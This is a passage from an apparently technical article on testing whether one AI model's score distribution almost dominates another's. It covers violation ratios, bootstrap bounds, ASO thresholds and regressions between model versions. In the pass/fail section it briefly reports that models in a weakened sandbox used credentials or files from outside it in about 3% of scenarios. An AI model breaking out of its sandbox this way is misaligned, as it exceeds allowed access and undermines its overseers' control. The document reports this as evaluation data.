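Dominance in its basic form compares one number per answer, but most evaluations score an answer on several metrics, such as accuracy and politeness. Nitsure and colleagues combine the metrics using the idea of a portfolio from finance. They replace each score with its percentile among the answers of all the models in the comparison, then take a weighted geometric mean of the percentiles. A very bad result on one metric lowers this combined score more than it would lower an ordinary average. With two equally weighted metrics, an answer at the 90th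 percentile on one and the 10th on the other gets √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5.

Percentiles make metrics with different units comparable, but they discard the distances between scores. With only Old and New and a single metric, zeros make up 0.5% of the pooled answers and 0.7s make up the next 25%. A score of 0 becomes 0.005, a 0.7 becomes 0.255, and a 0.9 becomes 1. The gap between New's failures and Old's weaker answers shrinks from 0.7 to 0.25, while New's gains grow from 0.2 to 0.745. The squared first-order ratio drops from 0.20 to 0.002, and the MVR from 0.067 to 0.007.

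As with the scale-free indices, relabeling the zeros as −10 would change nothing. This treatment understates the severity of rare failures most, because the fewer catastrophic answers there are, the closer their percentile is to that of the mediocre answers just above them.

Nitsure and colleagues also tried a portfolio that accounts for how the metrics vary together. It scores each answer by the share of pooled answers that score lower on every metric. This took about an hour and a half to compute for 5,000 items, compared with less than a second for the geometric mean, and it needs more data to give stable rankings.

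### Results on instructions and toxicity

The first application to language models used Mix-Instruct, a dataset of instructions with reference answers. Nitsure and colleagues compared 12 models on its 5,000 test items, using eight automatic metrics that include measures of how closely an answer matches the reference. They also used ChatGPT's judgments of which of two models gave the better answer, as a substitute for human judgment.

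With relative second-order dominance, the ranking from the portfolio agreed fairly well with the ranking from ChatGPT's grades. Their Kendall rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.75, which means they put about 86% of pairs in the same order. Rankings by mean win rate agreed less well with ChatGPT's and changed more when the researchers used smaller samples.

Win rates ignore the size of a win, so a loss of 0.7 counts the same as a loss of 0.01. Nitsure and colleagues argue that this can make risky models look good, and their main example is Flan-T5, which did much better by mean win rate than by dominance. But Flan-T5 was hardly a good model with rare lapses, since ChatGPT's grades also put it clearly behind another model, Open Assistant. The example is evidence that dominance rankings can identify a model whose answers are often poor, but it doesn't show that they would identify New.

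The comparison with ChatGPT is also partly circular. Nitsure and colleagues turned ChatGPT's grades into a ranking with relative second-order dominance, the method they were evaluating. Some of the agreement may come from using the same method for both rankings, an advantage that mean win rate didn't have.

Their second application is more relevant to safety. They gave about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless prompts to five open models and had each model complete every prompt ten times. Perspective API, an automatic classifier of abusive language, scored the text on six metrics, including insults, threats and profanity. The table ranks the models from least to most toxic on both sets of prompts combined, first using scores for the completion alone and then using scores for the prompt and completion together.

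| Model | Rank, completion only | Rank, prompt and completion |
|---|---|---|
| MPT 30B | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 4 |
| Falcon 40B | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 | 5 |

Larger Llama models were more toxic, which Nitsure and colleagues note is consistent with another benchmark. Falcon's move from fourth to second place shows how much a model's rank can depend on which text the classifier reads. Rank also depends on the prompts, since MPT stood out on the toxic ones and Llama 2 7B on the harmless ones.

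First-order and second-order dominance ranked the models identically on the combined prompts, so the second-order test's greater sensitivity to risk made no difference there. The rankings are also purely relative. They place MPT above Llama 2 70B but don't show whether the gap is large enough to affect a decision, or whether any of the five models produces a severe threat once in ten thousand completions.

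### Dominance on several metrics at once

The portfolio's geometric mean combines the metrics separately for each answer, so it captures some of the dependencies between them. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) therefore went a little too far in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* when they objected that a portfolio ignores these dependencies. Suppose half of one model's answers are both helpful and safe and half are neither, while half of another's are only helpful and half are only safe. Each metric on its own has the same distribution for both models, but the portfolio gives the first model a mix of high and low values and the second the same middling value every time. A portfolio must still fix the trade-off between the metrics in advance.

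Under multivariate first-order dominance, model A dominates model B if an evaluator can match the two models' answers so that each of A's answers is at least as good as its partner on every metric. This requires no trade-off between metrics, and the partners needn't be answers to the same prompt. Usually no such matching exists, so Rioux and colleagues look for the matching with the smallest total violation. They divide that violation by the smallest total difference of any matching, counting differences in both directions. With a single metric and squared gaps, the result is the squared violation ratio.

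Finding the best matching is an optimal transport problem, the general problem of turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. With many metrics, this is difficult for two reasons. Matching 5,000 answers from one model with 5,000 from another means solving for 25 million unknowns. The estimation error can also shrink very slowly as the number of answers *n* grows, in proportion to *n*^(−1/*d*) for *d* metrics. At that rate, halving the error with eight metrics would take 256 times as many answers.

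To get around both problems, Rioux and colleagues add a penalty that favors matchings that spread each answer over many partners. This makes the calculation much faster and the estimates more reliable, but changes the problem slightly. Their statistical theory also requires a smoother measure of violation than the squared gap. One candidate is the logistic function log(1 + e^(*βz*)), where *z* is the amount by which A is behind and *β* controls how sharply the function bends. It never reaches zero, even where A is ahead. With *β* = 10 and no penalty, a model that leads by exactly 0.2 on every answer would get a ratio of 0.056 on a single metric, even though it dominates perfectly. Ratios based on this function therefore aren't comparable with the other ratios, or with each other if *β* differs.

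Rioux and colleagues applied the test to language models scored on several metrics, and reported that accounting for dependencies between the metrics gives a more robust ordering of the models.

Squared multivariate ratios can also produce inconsistent rankings, since a single metric is a special case. Two more recent proposals avoid this by leaving the gaps unsquared. Müller and Wiesel divide the smallest total violation by the sum of that violation and the gain in average scores. Their ratio requires solving one transport problem instead of two, and it gives a transitive order. Light (2026), in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, independently derived an equivalent rule and added finite-sample guarantees whose error terms don't grow explicitly with the number of metrics. Light tested the rule on delivery times and customer reviews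 for two groups of online sellers. The better group had the higher average on every measure but failed exact dominance because of a small part of one delivery measure, and the rule showed that this failure was minor.

All of these multivariate rules let a gain on one metric make up for a loss on another. Suppose an old model scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety on every answer, and a new one scores 0.8 on both. The new model scores lower on safety every time, but its squared ratio, without the smoothing or the penalty, is only 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.10. The unsquared ratio is 0.25.

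Light's rule lets the evaluator weight the metrics. If a point of safety counts more than three times as much as a point of helpfulness, the new model no longer wins. With any smaller weight, the new model still wins at some tolerance, so an evaluator who won't accept any loss of safety has to test the safety scores separately.

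## Testing almost dominance from a finite sample

The ratios so far describe full score distributions, but a test suite is only a sample of the prompts a model could face. In a random sample of 100 prompts, there is a 37% chance that New has no failures, which would make the estimated MVR zero. Before claiming almost dominance, an evaluator needs evidence that the true MVR is small, not just the sample estimate.

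### Why data can't establish strict dominance

Suppose a model called Flawless scores 0.9 on every prompt, so it has exact first-order dominance over Old. A near-copy of Flawless scores 0 on one prompt in a million and 0.9 on the rest, so it doesn't dominate Old. But in a sample of 10,000 prompts, there is a 99% chance that its scores are identical to those of Flawless.

No test can tell Flawless from the near-copy when their scores are the same. If a test wrongly declares dominance for the near-copy at most 5% of the time, it can correctly declare dominance for Flawless at most about 6% of the time. Making the near-copy's failures even rarer lowers that limit to 5%, the rate an evaluator would get by ignoring the scores and declaring dominance at random one time in 20. Baíllo and colleagues describe the general problem. When one distribution dominates another, there is usually a pair of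 distributions arbitrarily close to them in which the first doesn't dominate the second.

Most tests therefore make dominance the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands unless there is strong evidence against it. Such a test can show that dominance fails, but a failure to reject dominance is not evidence for it. Smaller samples make a failure to reject more likely. With 20 prompts, there is an 82% chance that New has no failures in the sample, and then no sensible test would reject its dominance over Old.

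Some new tests have the same limitation. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) develops a test that remains valid however often an evaluator checks the results and whenever they stop. A developer could run it as scores come in and stop once there was enough evidence that Old had some advantage over New. The test can't establish that Old has no advantage, and the paper only sketches the complementary problem of showing that one option has a definite advantage over another. *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications* (2026) offers a test for paired scores, but its null hypothesis is also dominance.

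Strict tests can be inconclusive even when a comparison is lopsided. In a study of US wages from 1976 to 2013, Maasoumi and Wang couldn't establish that men's wages dominated women's, at either first or second order, in 12 of the years. They suggested that women being worse off was not a robust claim for those years. Baíllo and colleagues point out that in some years the curves crossed among the very lowest wages, while men were generally ahead everywhere else.

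### Making almost dominance the alternative

A tolerance avoids this problem. The MVR over Old is zero for Flawless and 0.000007 for its near-copy, so both pass at a tolerance of 0.05 and the test no longer needs to distinguish them. The hard cases are now the pairs with an MVR close to 0.05, and more data can separate those from the rest.

Baíllo and colleagues set out three tests, where *ε* is the tolerance:

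| Null hypothesis | Alternative | What rejecting the null supports |
|---|---|---|
| MVR ≥ *ε* | MVR < *ε* | The favored model almost dominates the other |
| MVR ≤ *ε* | MVR > *ε* | The violation is larger than the tolerance |
| MVR = *ε* | MVR ≠ *ε* | The MVR differs from *ε* in one direction or the other |

A developer who wants to claim that New almost dominates Old needs the first test, and a critic who wants to refute that claim needs the second. If neither test rejects its null hypothesis, the sample is too small to determine whether New almost dominates Old at that tolerance.

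An earlier proposal, in *Make Almost Stochastic Dominance really Almost*, made almost dominance the null hypothesis. That is the wrong way round for this purpose, because a pass could again mean only that there wasn't much data. Guo and colleagues also suggested a shortcut, though they concede that it doesn't match the definition of almost dominance. It compares the two CDFs at a grid of scores, and an evaluator would conclude that there is almost dominance if the favored model were significantly ahead at more than half of the points and significantly behind at a share of them smaller than the tolerance. On an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1, New is behind Old at about 70% of the points and ahead at about 20%, so New would fail badly despite an MVR of only 0.067.

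### The bootstrap test, step by step

The bootstrap is a way of estimating how much a result would vary between samples when only one sample is available. It treats the sample as if it were the whole population and draws new samples from it. The test for almost dominance works as follows:

1. Choose the tolerance and the significance level, which is usually 5%.
2. From New's scores, draw the same number of scores at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some scores will come up several times and others not at all. Do the same for Old.
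3. Calculate the MVR of the resampled scores.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times. Baíllo and colleagues used 2,000 repetitions.
5. Sort the resulting MVRs and find the 95th percentile. This is an upper bound on the true MVR with roughly 95% confidence.
6. Claim almost dominance only if the upper bound is below the tolerance.

The 5th percentile gives a lower bound in the same way. If that bound is above the tolerance, the evaluator can conclude that the violation is too large.

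The table gives approximate bounds for New over Old when each sample happens to contain exactly the expected share of each score.

| Prompts per model | Zeros in New's sample | Estimated MVR | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.067 | 0.034 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.077 |

The estimate is the same in every row, but the conclusion depends on the sample size. At a tolerance of 0.10, New fails with 100 prompts, is borderline with 1,000 and passes comfortably with 10,000. At a tolerance of 0.05, the two smaller samples are inconclusive because the tolerance lies between the lower and upper bounds. With 10,000 prompts, the lower bound is above 0.05, which is evidence that New does not almost dominate Old at that tolerance.

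Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the number of zeros. Another sample of 1,000 prompts could easily have produced six or 14 failures instead of ten. If a sample contains no failures, no resample can contain any, so the upper bound would be zero no matter how often New fails on other prompts.

The steps above treat the two samples as independent, but evaluators usually give both models the same prompts. Baíllo and colleagues note that similar theory holds for matched pairs as long as the two sets of scores aren't too closely dependent. In that case, the evaluator should resample prompts and keep both models' scores for each one, or resample whole clusters if the prompts are related.

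Their test appeared in a journal in 2025, as did work by Song and Sun. Song and Sun developed bootstrap methods mainly for almost dominance between income distributions and showed that these methods extend to almost stochastic dominance.

### Score ranges where the curves coincide

The plain bootstrap can give wrong results if the two CDFs coincide over a range of scores, called the contact set. Crossing at a single score doesn't cause this problem.

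Two models' CDFs are more likely to coincide over a range of scores when the rubric has a few fixed levels, especially if neither model receives some of them. Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 to 10, each model scores 3 or lower on 5% of prompts, and neither ever gets a 4, 5 or 6. Both CDFs are then exactly 0.05 from 3 up to, but not including, 7. If the models did receive scores of 4, 5 and 6, their CDFs would also have to match at each of those scores to coincide over the same range.

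Two versions of a model that use the same safety filter could well have equal shares of low scores. Nearly equal shares can cause much the same problem in a sample of ordinary size.

In samples of 1,000 prompts, one of these models might have 47 low scores and the other 53. The true gap between the CDFs is zero, so sampling noise can only add to the area between them. But the bootstrap treats the observed gap of 0.006 as real, so resampling can shrink the gap as well as widen it. The resampled areas therefore vary differently from areas in fresh samples. More data doesn't fix this, because the noise and the observed gap shrink together.

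Points where the two CDFs meet cause a problem only if the shared value is strictly between 0 and 1. New's and Old's CDFs coincide at scores above 0.9, but this is harmless because both equal 1 there in every sample, so there is no sampling noise.

The modified bootstrap starts from a different test statistic. With *D* as the difference in averages and *W* as the Wasserstein-1 distance, the statistic is

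*T* = *D* − (1 − 2*ε*)*W*,

which is positive when the MVR is below the tolerance and negative when it is above it. For New and Old, *T* is 0.007 at a tolerance of 0.10 and −0.0035 at a tolerance of 0.05. The evaluator then works out how large *T* would have to be to rule out chance:

1. Choose a small cutoff for the gap between the two sample CDFs.
2. Wherever the gap is at or below the cutoff, assume that the true gap is zero, and count any change from resampling as an addition to *W*.
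3. Everywhere else, let a change from resampling either increase or decrease *W*, depending on its direction.
4. Use the resulting spread of values to set the critical value, and claim almost dominance only if *T*, scaled for the sample size, exceeds it.

The cutoff has to shrink as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sampling noise does. *T* depends on the tolerance, so finding the smallest tolerance at which a model passes requires repeating the test over a range of tolerances.

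Before this test, Linton, Song and Whang (2008), in *Bootstrap tests of stochastic dominance with asymptotic similarity on the boundary*, estimated the contact set to improve tests of strict dominance. Arvanitis, McGee and Post (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood Tests for Pairwise Stochastic Dominance*, used an estimated contact set in a test for time series, where each observation may depend on earlier ones.

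Baíllo and colleagues checked the modified version on simulated distributions that coincide over part of their range. It performed well with several cutoffs, and best with small ones, which were about 0.0016 or less with 5,000 values per group. In samples of this size, the empirical CDFs will often differ by more than that even where the true CDFs are identical, so the modified test seems to work even when it misses part of the contact set.

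They also applied it to the hourly pay of 19,719 women and 15,834 men in Spain's public sector. The CDFs of women's and men's pay appear to coincide at the lowest wages. Men's pay almost dominated women's at a tolerance of 0.0016 for every cutoff they tried.

### How much data the test needs

To test the plain bootstrap, Baíllo and colleagues simulated 500 pairs of samples for each of several scenarios and sample sizes, from 1,000 to 50,000 values per group, and resampled each pair 2,000 times. As the samples grew, the test nearly always detected almost dominance when the true MVR was below the tolerance, and its false-positive rate stayed at or below 5% when the MVR was at or above it.

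How quickly this happened depended on where the CDFs crossed. In one scenario, they crossed at the median, with plenty of values on both sides, and the false-positive rate was close to 5% or lower at every sample size. In another, only 2.3% of the values in each group were above the crossing. The whole violation depended on those few values, and the test needed much larger samples before its error rate settled near 5%.

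New is more like the second case, since only 1% of its scores lie below the crossing at 0.7. Its scores can't fall below 0, which limits how much each failure can add to the violation, whereas the simulated values had no upper limit. But even the smallest simulated sample is larger than the 901 prompts in *SHARP*, which is a reason for caution about claims from test suites of that size.

The upper bound can be far above the estimate, as it was in the Spanish wage data. For full-time workers in their twenties, the estimated MVR of men's wages over women's was 0.0007. With 6,100 women and 9,249 men in the sample, the 95% upper bound was 0.047. This is just under 0.05, so men's wages almost dominated women's at that tolerance.

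If the estimate were exact, everyone whose marginal utility varies by a factor of up to about 1,400 would prefer the men's distribution. The upper bound supports that conclusion only for factors up to about 20. Even with more than 15,000 observations and a tiny estimated violation, the comparison did not pass at 0.0014, the tolerance that covered every policyholder in the insurance study. In the full sample of 94,168 women and 122,558 men, the estimate was zero and the upper bound was 0.000004.

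### Almost Stochastic Order

ASO, the test that machine-learning researchers are more likely to use, also produces an upper bound, but for the squared violation ratio. Ulmer and colleagues describe the algorithm. It calculates the ratio for the original scores, resamples each model's scores many times, and recalculates the ratio each time. At 95% confidence, the bound is

upper bound = estimated ratio + 1.645 × *s*,

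where *s* is the standard deviation of the resampled ratios. The evaluator declares a winner if the bound is below a threshold.

Adding a multiple of the standard deviation works only if the estimates roughly follow a normal distribution. Baíllo and colleagues found that the normal approximation was accurate only in very large samples for the quantities they studied, so they used percentiles of the resampled MVRs instead.

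With 1,000 prompts per model and ten zeros for New, the ASO bound for New over Old is about 0.28, so New passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.2. More data would bring the bound closer to the true ratio, but that ratio is exactly 0.20, so New should pass at 0.2 only by chance, however large the sample.

The software also approximates the ratio by comparing quantiles at evenly spaced points, so it can skip the worst scores. With a spacing of 0.005 and 1,000 scores, the first point falls on the fifth-lowest score, and a model with four zeros would look as if it had none. For safety uses, the spacing should be no larger than one divided by the number of scores.

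Ulmer and colleagues tested ASO on small samples of simulated scores. To measure false positives, they drew both samples from the same distribution. To measure misses, they drew them from two normal distributions with the same spread and means a third of a standard deviation apart. The distribution with the higher mean exactly dominated the other, so a perfect test would always have found a winner. The table compares ASO with the t-test, a standard test for a difference in averages, on normally distributed scores.

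| Scores per model | ASO false positives, threshold 0.2 | ASO false positives, threshold 0.5 | ASO misses, threshold 0.2 | t-test misses, 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0% | 21.6% | 87.0% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 20.4% | 86.8% | 83.6% |
| 15 | 4.2% | 19.0% | 84.0% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 17.0% | 84.8% | 73.2% |

When two methods were identical, ASO with a threshold of 0.5, which Dror and colleagues used, wrongly rated the first as better than the second about a fifth of the time. This is a strong argument against that threshold. At 0.2, the false-positive rate was similar to that of a conventional test at the 5% level, and Ulmer and colleagues recommend 0.2 as an acceptable compromise between false positives and false negatives.

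However, the test misses many real differences, and increasing the number of scores per model from five to 20 hardly helped. For a lopsided distribution made from two normal ones, ASO missed 85% of differences with 20 scores per model, while a permutation test missed 20%. A permutation test shuffles the scores between the models to see what differences chance alone would produce. ASO was more cautious for this distribution, with no false positives in 500 simulations, compared with about 5% for the permutation test.

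The recommended threshold therefore comes from error rates in samples of five to 20 scores, not from a judgment about how large a violation is acceptable. With thousands of prompts, the sampling error is much smaller, so a threshold of 0.2 mainly determines how much real violation the evaluator will overlook, and using it for that purpose needs a separate justification.

ASO also assumes that scores lie in a bounded range with no gaps. Nitsure and colleagues make a similar assumption for their second-order test, and also require the scores to have a smooth density, which rules out rubrics with a few fixed levels. (Their printed rejection rule multiplies by the variance where the standard deviation belongs, so it needs correcting before use.)

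Neither New nor Old meets these conditions, because both have gaps between their scores. The bound is still reasonable for them in large samples, because the squared ratio changes smoothly with New's failure rate. The bound is least reliable when both models have a gap at the same share of prompts. If each scores 0 on 5% of prompts and at least 0.8 on the rest, their CDFs coincide from 0 to 0.8, and small differences in the number of sampled failures can produce large violations in either direction.

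### Two nearly equal models

When two models have almost the same score distribution, the violating area and the total area are both close to zero, so their ratio approaches 0/0. Tiny differences between samples can then change the ratio substantially.

Two identical copies of Old are an extreme example. Suppose each takes a test with 1,000 prompts, and the first scores 0.7 on 480 prompts while the second scores 0.7 on 520. The first copy is ahead at every position where the sample scores differ, so its estimated MVR is zero. Fewer than 5% of resamples reverse the order, so the upper bound is also zero, and an evaluator would report perfect dominance between two identical models.

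A gap this large in favor of the first copy occurs by chance in about one comparison in 20, and equally often in favor of the second. An upper bound of zero would be just as common with 100,000 prompts, although the winner's average score would typically be only about 0.001 higher. The MVR of two identical distributions is zero by convention, so the claim of dominance is technically not false, but it would be a poor reason to replace one copy with the other.

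The formulas for sampling error show the same weakness. The one Baíllo and colleagues derive for the MVR has the distance *W* in the denominator. If *W* halves and the noise in the two areas stays the same, the error doubles, and the evaluator needs four times as much data to restore the original precision. Nitsure and colleagues' variance formula for their second-order ratio also has the distance between the models in the denominator.

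Müller and Wiesel proved a bound on how much a small change in a distribution can raise the violation ratio, but it doesn't help much here either, because it becomes very loose as the averages get closer.

The upper bound can at least show when an estimated MVR looks better than it is. When Baíllo and colleagues compared the nearly identical Spanish income curves for 2008 and 2010, the upper bound was far larger than the estimate. The curves for 2008 and 2016 were further apart, and the upper bound was 0.082.

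Their theoretical guarantee also applies only to one fixed pair of distributions at a time. As the sample grows, the false-positive rate for that pair ends up at or below the chosen level, but no single sample size is guaranteed to be large enough for every pair. Nearly equal models are an obvious case where a given sample may be too small. A guarantee that covers all pairs at once is called uniform. *Uniform Inference for Almost Stochastic Dominance*, a Cambridge working paper announced in August 2026, addresses this problem for almost dominance.

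### What to report

An evaluator who claims that one model almost dominates another should report at least the following:

- **The tolerance, fixed before testing, and the reason for it.** Otherwise, anyone could wait for the upper bound and then defend a tolerance just above it. The score scale needs fixing at the same time.
- **The estimated MVR and its 95% upper bound.** The claim depends on the upper bound, which also lets readers with a stricter tolerance draw their own conclusions. The report should say how many prompts there were, how the evaluator resampled them, and whether the ratio is the MVR or the squared version.
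- **The difference in average scores, with its margin of error.** This shows whether the models differ enough for the ranking to matter. The Wasserstein-1 distance is worth adding, since the two numbers together give the MVR.
- **A plot of both CDFs.** This shows where the violation lies, which no ratio can do.

Anyone comparing many pairs of models should also correct for the number of tests, because a false positive rate of one in 20 makes at least one false positive likely across many tests. The package from Ulmer and colleagues makes this correction by default when comparing several models at once.

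With 10,000 prompts per model and the expected number of failures, the report comparing New and Old might list a tolerance of 0.10, an estimated MVR of 0.067 with an upper bound of 0.077, and a lead in average score of 0.091 ± 0.003. The plot would show that the entire violation comes from the 100 prompts on which New scored 0, so a reader would know which answers to ask for.

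## What dominance says about individual prompts

A plot of both CDFs shows that New scored 0 on 100 prompts, but not how Old scored on the same 100. Calling New better could mean that its average is higher, that its score distribution has first-order dominance over Old's, or that it scores at least as high as Old on every prompt. If New scores at least as high on every prompt, it also has first-order dominance (unless the two models' scores are identical), and first-order dominance implies a higher average. But New can have a higher average without first-order dominance, and it can have first-order dominance while scoring lower than Old on some prompts.

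As del Barrio and colleagues explain, dominance requires only that the two models' scores can be paired so that the dominant model's score is never lower. The paired scores can come from different prompts, so the dominant model may still score lower than the other on some prompts.

### Pass/fail scores

If every answer either passes or fails, dominance adds nothing to a comparison of averages. Let a fail score 0 and a pass score 1. A model with a pass rate of *p* has a CDF of 1 − *p* at every score from 0 up to 1. Two such CDFs are flat lines that never cross, so the model with the higher pass rate always has exact first-order dominance and an MVR of 0. Its expected utility is

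*u*(0) + *p* × [*u*(1) − *u*(0)],

so everyone who prefers a pass to a fail ranks models by pass rate, and no tolerance can change the result.

Many published safety results are of this kind. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that an AI agent is supposed to stay inside. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. On a benchmark of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%. Mythos strictly dominates Opus in both cases, so the MVR is 0 in both, although the lead is 0.2 percentage points in the first and 8.3 in the second.

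A significance test doesn't help much either. Each bootstrap resample gives an MVR of 0 if Mythos leads and 1 if Opus leads, so the upper bound is 0 only if Opus leads in no more than 5% of resamples, which makes this an ordinary test for a difference between two pass rates. If the sandbox rates came from 1,000 scenarios per model, Mythos would lead in fewer than 60% of resamples. Detecting a gap that small would take about 42,000 scenarios per model.

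The rates also don't show whether Mythos and Opus found the same vulnerabilities. Mythos missed about 190, and Opus may have found anywhere from none to all of those.

### Scores that carry more information

Comparing two models' score distributions can show more than comparing their averages only if the models have at least three different scores between them. New and Old have exactly three: 0, 0.7 and 0.9. A graded rubric can provide enough scores, for example by giving different grades to a refusal, a vague reply and working instructions, but the distances between the grades must be meaningful.

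Evaluators can also run each prompt many times and use the model's success rate on that prompt as its score. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, with 1,024 answers from each of six models to each of 1,418 problems. In one of the 108 combinations of model and benchmark, every success rate was exactly 0 or 1, so the repeated runs added nothing. In the other 107, the model solved some problems only part of the time.

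Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that a single deterministic run per prompt makes a model look safer than it is, because rare dangerous answers appear only when evaluators sample repeatedly and vary the wording.

Too few runs also distort the MVR. Suppose New's and Old's scores are their true success rates, so that New never succeeds on 1% of prompts and succeeds 90% of the time on the rest. With an unlimited supply of prompts, the MVR would still depend on the number of runs per prompt:

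| Runs per prompt | MVR, New over Old |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.057 |
| Unlimited | 0.067 |

With one run per prompt, every score is a pass or a fail, and the violation disappears. With ten, Old scores 0.3 or 0.4 by chance on some prompts where its true pass rate is 0.7. These low scores make New's shortfall at the low end of the distribution look smaller than it is. New would therefore meet a tolerance of 0.05 with ten runs per prompt but not with 100.

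An evaluator who uses success rates also needs a reason to care how failures are spread over prompts, since the average already determines how many runs fail. That reason can favor the model that second-order dominance ranks lower. Suppose one model always refuses half of all harmful requests and never refuses the other half, while a second model has a 50% chance of refusing any harmful request on each try. An attacker who tries each request ten times gets answers to half of them from the first model and to 99.9% from the second. Yet the second model has second-order dominance over the first, because its success rates have the same average and are less spread out.

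### A dominant model that gets much worse on one prompt

Two more invented models, Original and Update, take a test with four prompts.

| Prompt | Original | Update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.25 | −0.55 |

Sorted from worst to best, Update's scores are 0.25, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85. Each is 0.05 higher than Original's score at the same position, so Update has exact first-order dominance over Original and the MVR is 0. But Update's lowest score is on the fourth prompt, where Original scored highest.

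Some evaluators can reasonably ignore this. If the prompts are a random sample of what people ask, and nobody depends on any one kind of question, the only change is which question gets the worst answer. Dominance doesn't distinguish this situation from that of a clinic that uses the model only for questions like the fourth. The clinic now gets much worse answers, and better answers for other people don't make up for that.

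### The paired violation ratio

A simple way to measure such losses is to compare the models prompt by prompt. The paired violation ratio is the total of all losses divided by the total of all changes, with gains and losses both counted as positive amounts:

paired violation ratio = losses / (losses + gains)

For Update over Original, this is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.75), or 0.42.

Suppose an evaluator considers a point lost on one prompt to be *k* times as important as a point gained on another. They would approve of the update only if *k* is at most the ratio of gains to losses, which is 0.75/0.55, or about 1.4. If *k* were 1.5, they would keep Original.

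If the new model has the higher average, the paired violation ratio is never below the MVR. To prove this, let *P* be the average size of the change per prompt, ignoring its direction. Per prompt, gains plus losses equal *P*, and gains minus losses equal *D*, the difference in averages. Therefore

paired violation ratio = ½ × (1 − *D*/*P*).

This is the earlier formula for the MVR with *P* in place of the Wasserstein-1 distance *W*, which is the smallest average distance any pairing of the scores can give. Matching scores by prompt is one such pairing, so *P* is at least *W*. When *D* is positive, *D*/*P* is therefore at most *D*/*W*, and the paired ratio is at least the MVR. For Update and Original, *D* and *W* are both 0.05, but *P* is 0.325.

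The gap between the two ratios depends on the models. If all of New's zeros fall on prompts where Old scored 0.7, the paired ratio is 0.067, the same as the MVR. If they all fall on prompts where Old scored 0.9, it is 0.083. The range is narrow because New scores 0.9 on every other prompt and so can't score below Old there.

The paired ratio is also informative for pass/fail scores. For Mythos 5.2 over Opus 5.5 on the 1,829 vulnerabilities, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.36, depending on how many of the 190 vulnerabilities Mythos missed were found by Opus. Readers could calculate the exact ratio if a developer published both models' results for each vulnerability.

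Unlike the squared violation ratio, the paired ratio stays within a fixed tolerance over a series of updates if each update is within that tolerance. For example, if two successive updates each have a ratio of at most 0.2, so does the combined change. This is because the loss on a prompt over both updates is at most the sum of the two separate losses, while the change in average score is exactly the sum of the two separate changes.

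### Regressions between model versions

Machine-learning researchers have studied losses on individual prompts for years, mostly with right-or-wrong answers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) used the term negative flip for a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, and defined the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips. That rate can't exceed the new model's error rate, so it is hard to compare across models with different accuracy. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divided it by the new model's error rate, to get the share of the new model's errors that the old model didn't make.

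*MUSCLE* (2024) found that negative flip rates in language models reached more than 60% on some tasks, and that flips were more common when the overall improvement was small. It also found many flips on a summarization task with continuous scores, where even a tiny drop can count as a flip. The paired violation ratio avoids that problem by weighting each loss by its size.

More recent measurements show that regressions remain common in updates that clearly improve average performance. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 percentage points. On a set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125, and each update lost 10 to 17 of these, or at least 8%. (The loss would be a smaller share of all answers.)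 In an example outside programming, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer to a question about the loudest animal on Earth, the blue whale, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that predict which answers an update will lose. On multiple-choice questions, the losses were concentrated where the old model had been least confident, but this pattern was weaker for mathematics and weakest for code. No other signal worked across all tasks and updates. When they sent the riskiest 10% of prompts back to the old model, only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. For now, an evaluator has to run both versions on the prompts to find out which ones got worse.

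Some flips are due only to chance. If a model succeeds on a prompt 90% of the time, two runs of that model will give a right answer followed by a wrong one 9% of the time. Sheng and Lu reduced this randomness by always taking the most probable next word. That makes each answer reproducible, but it doesn't show whether the old model was reliably right or right only slightly more often than not.

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) instead ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each on an old and a new version of two models. It divided the change in each question's success rate by an estimate of the noise, and counted a question as reliably worse only if the result was below −1.96. If the noise followed a normal distribution, chance alone would still flag about 2.5% of unchanged questions, or 50 out of 2,000. The method also uses one noise estimate for all questions in a comparison, although success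 rates near 50% are noisier than those near 0 or 100%.

Preventing regressions can make a model worse in other ways. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) protects an image classifier's earlier decisions while it learns new categories, but this may leave the classifier worse at the new ones. Teaching a model to decline questions involves a similar trade-off, since it may start declining some it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses the negative flip rate to limit that loss.

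### How judge noise flatters the winner

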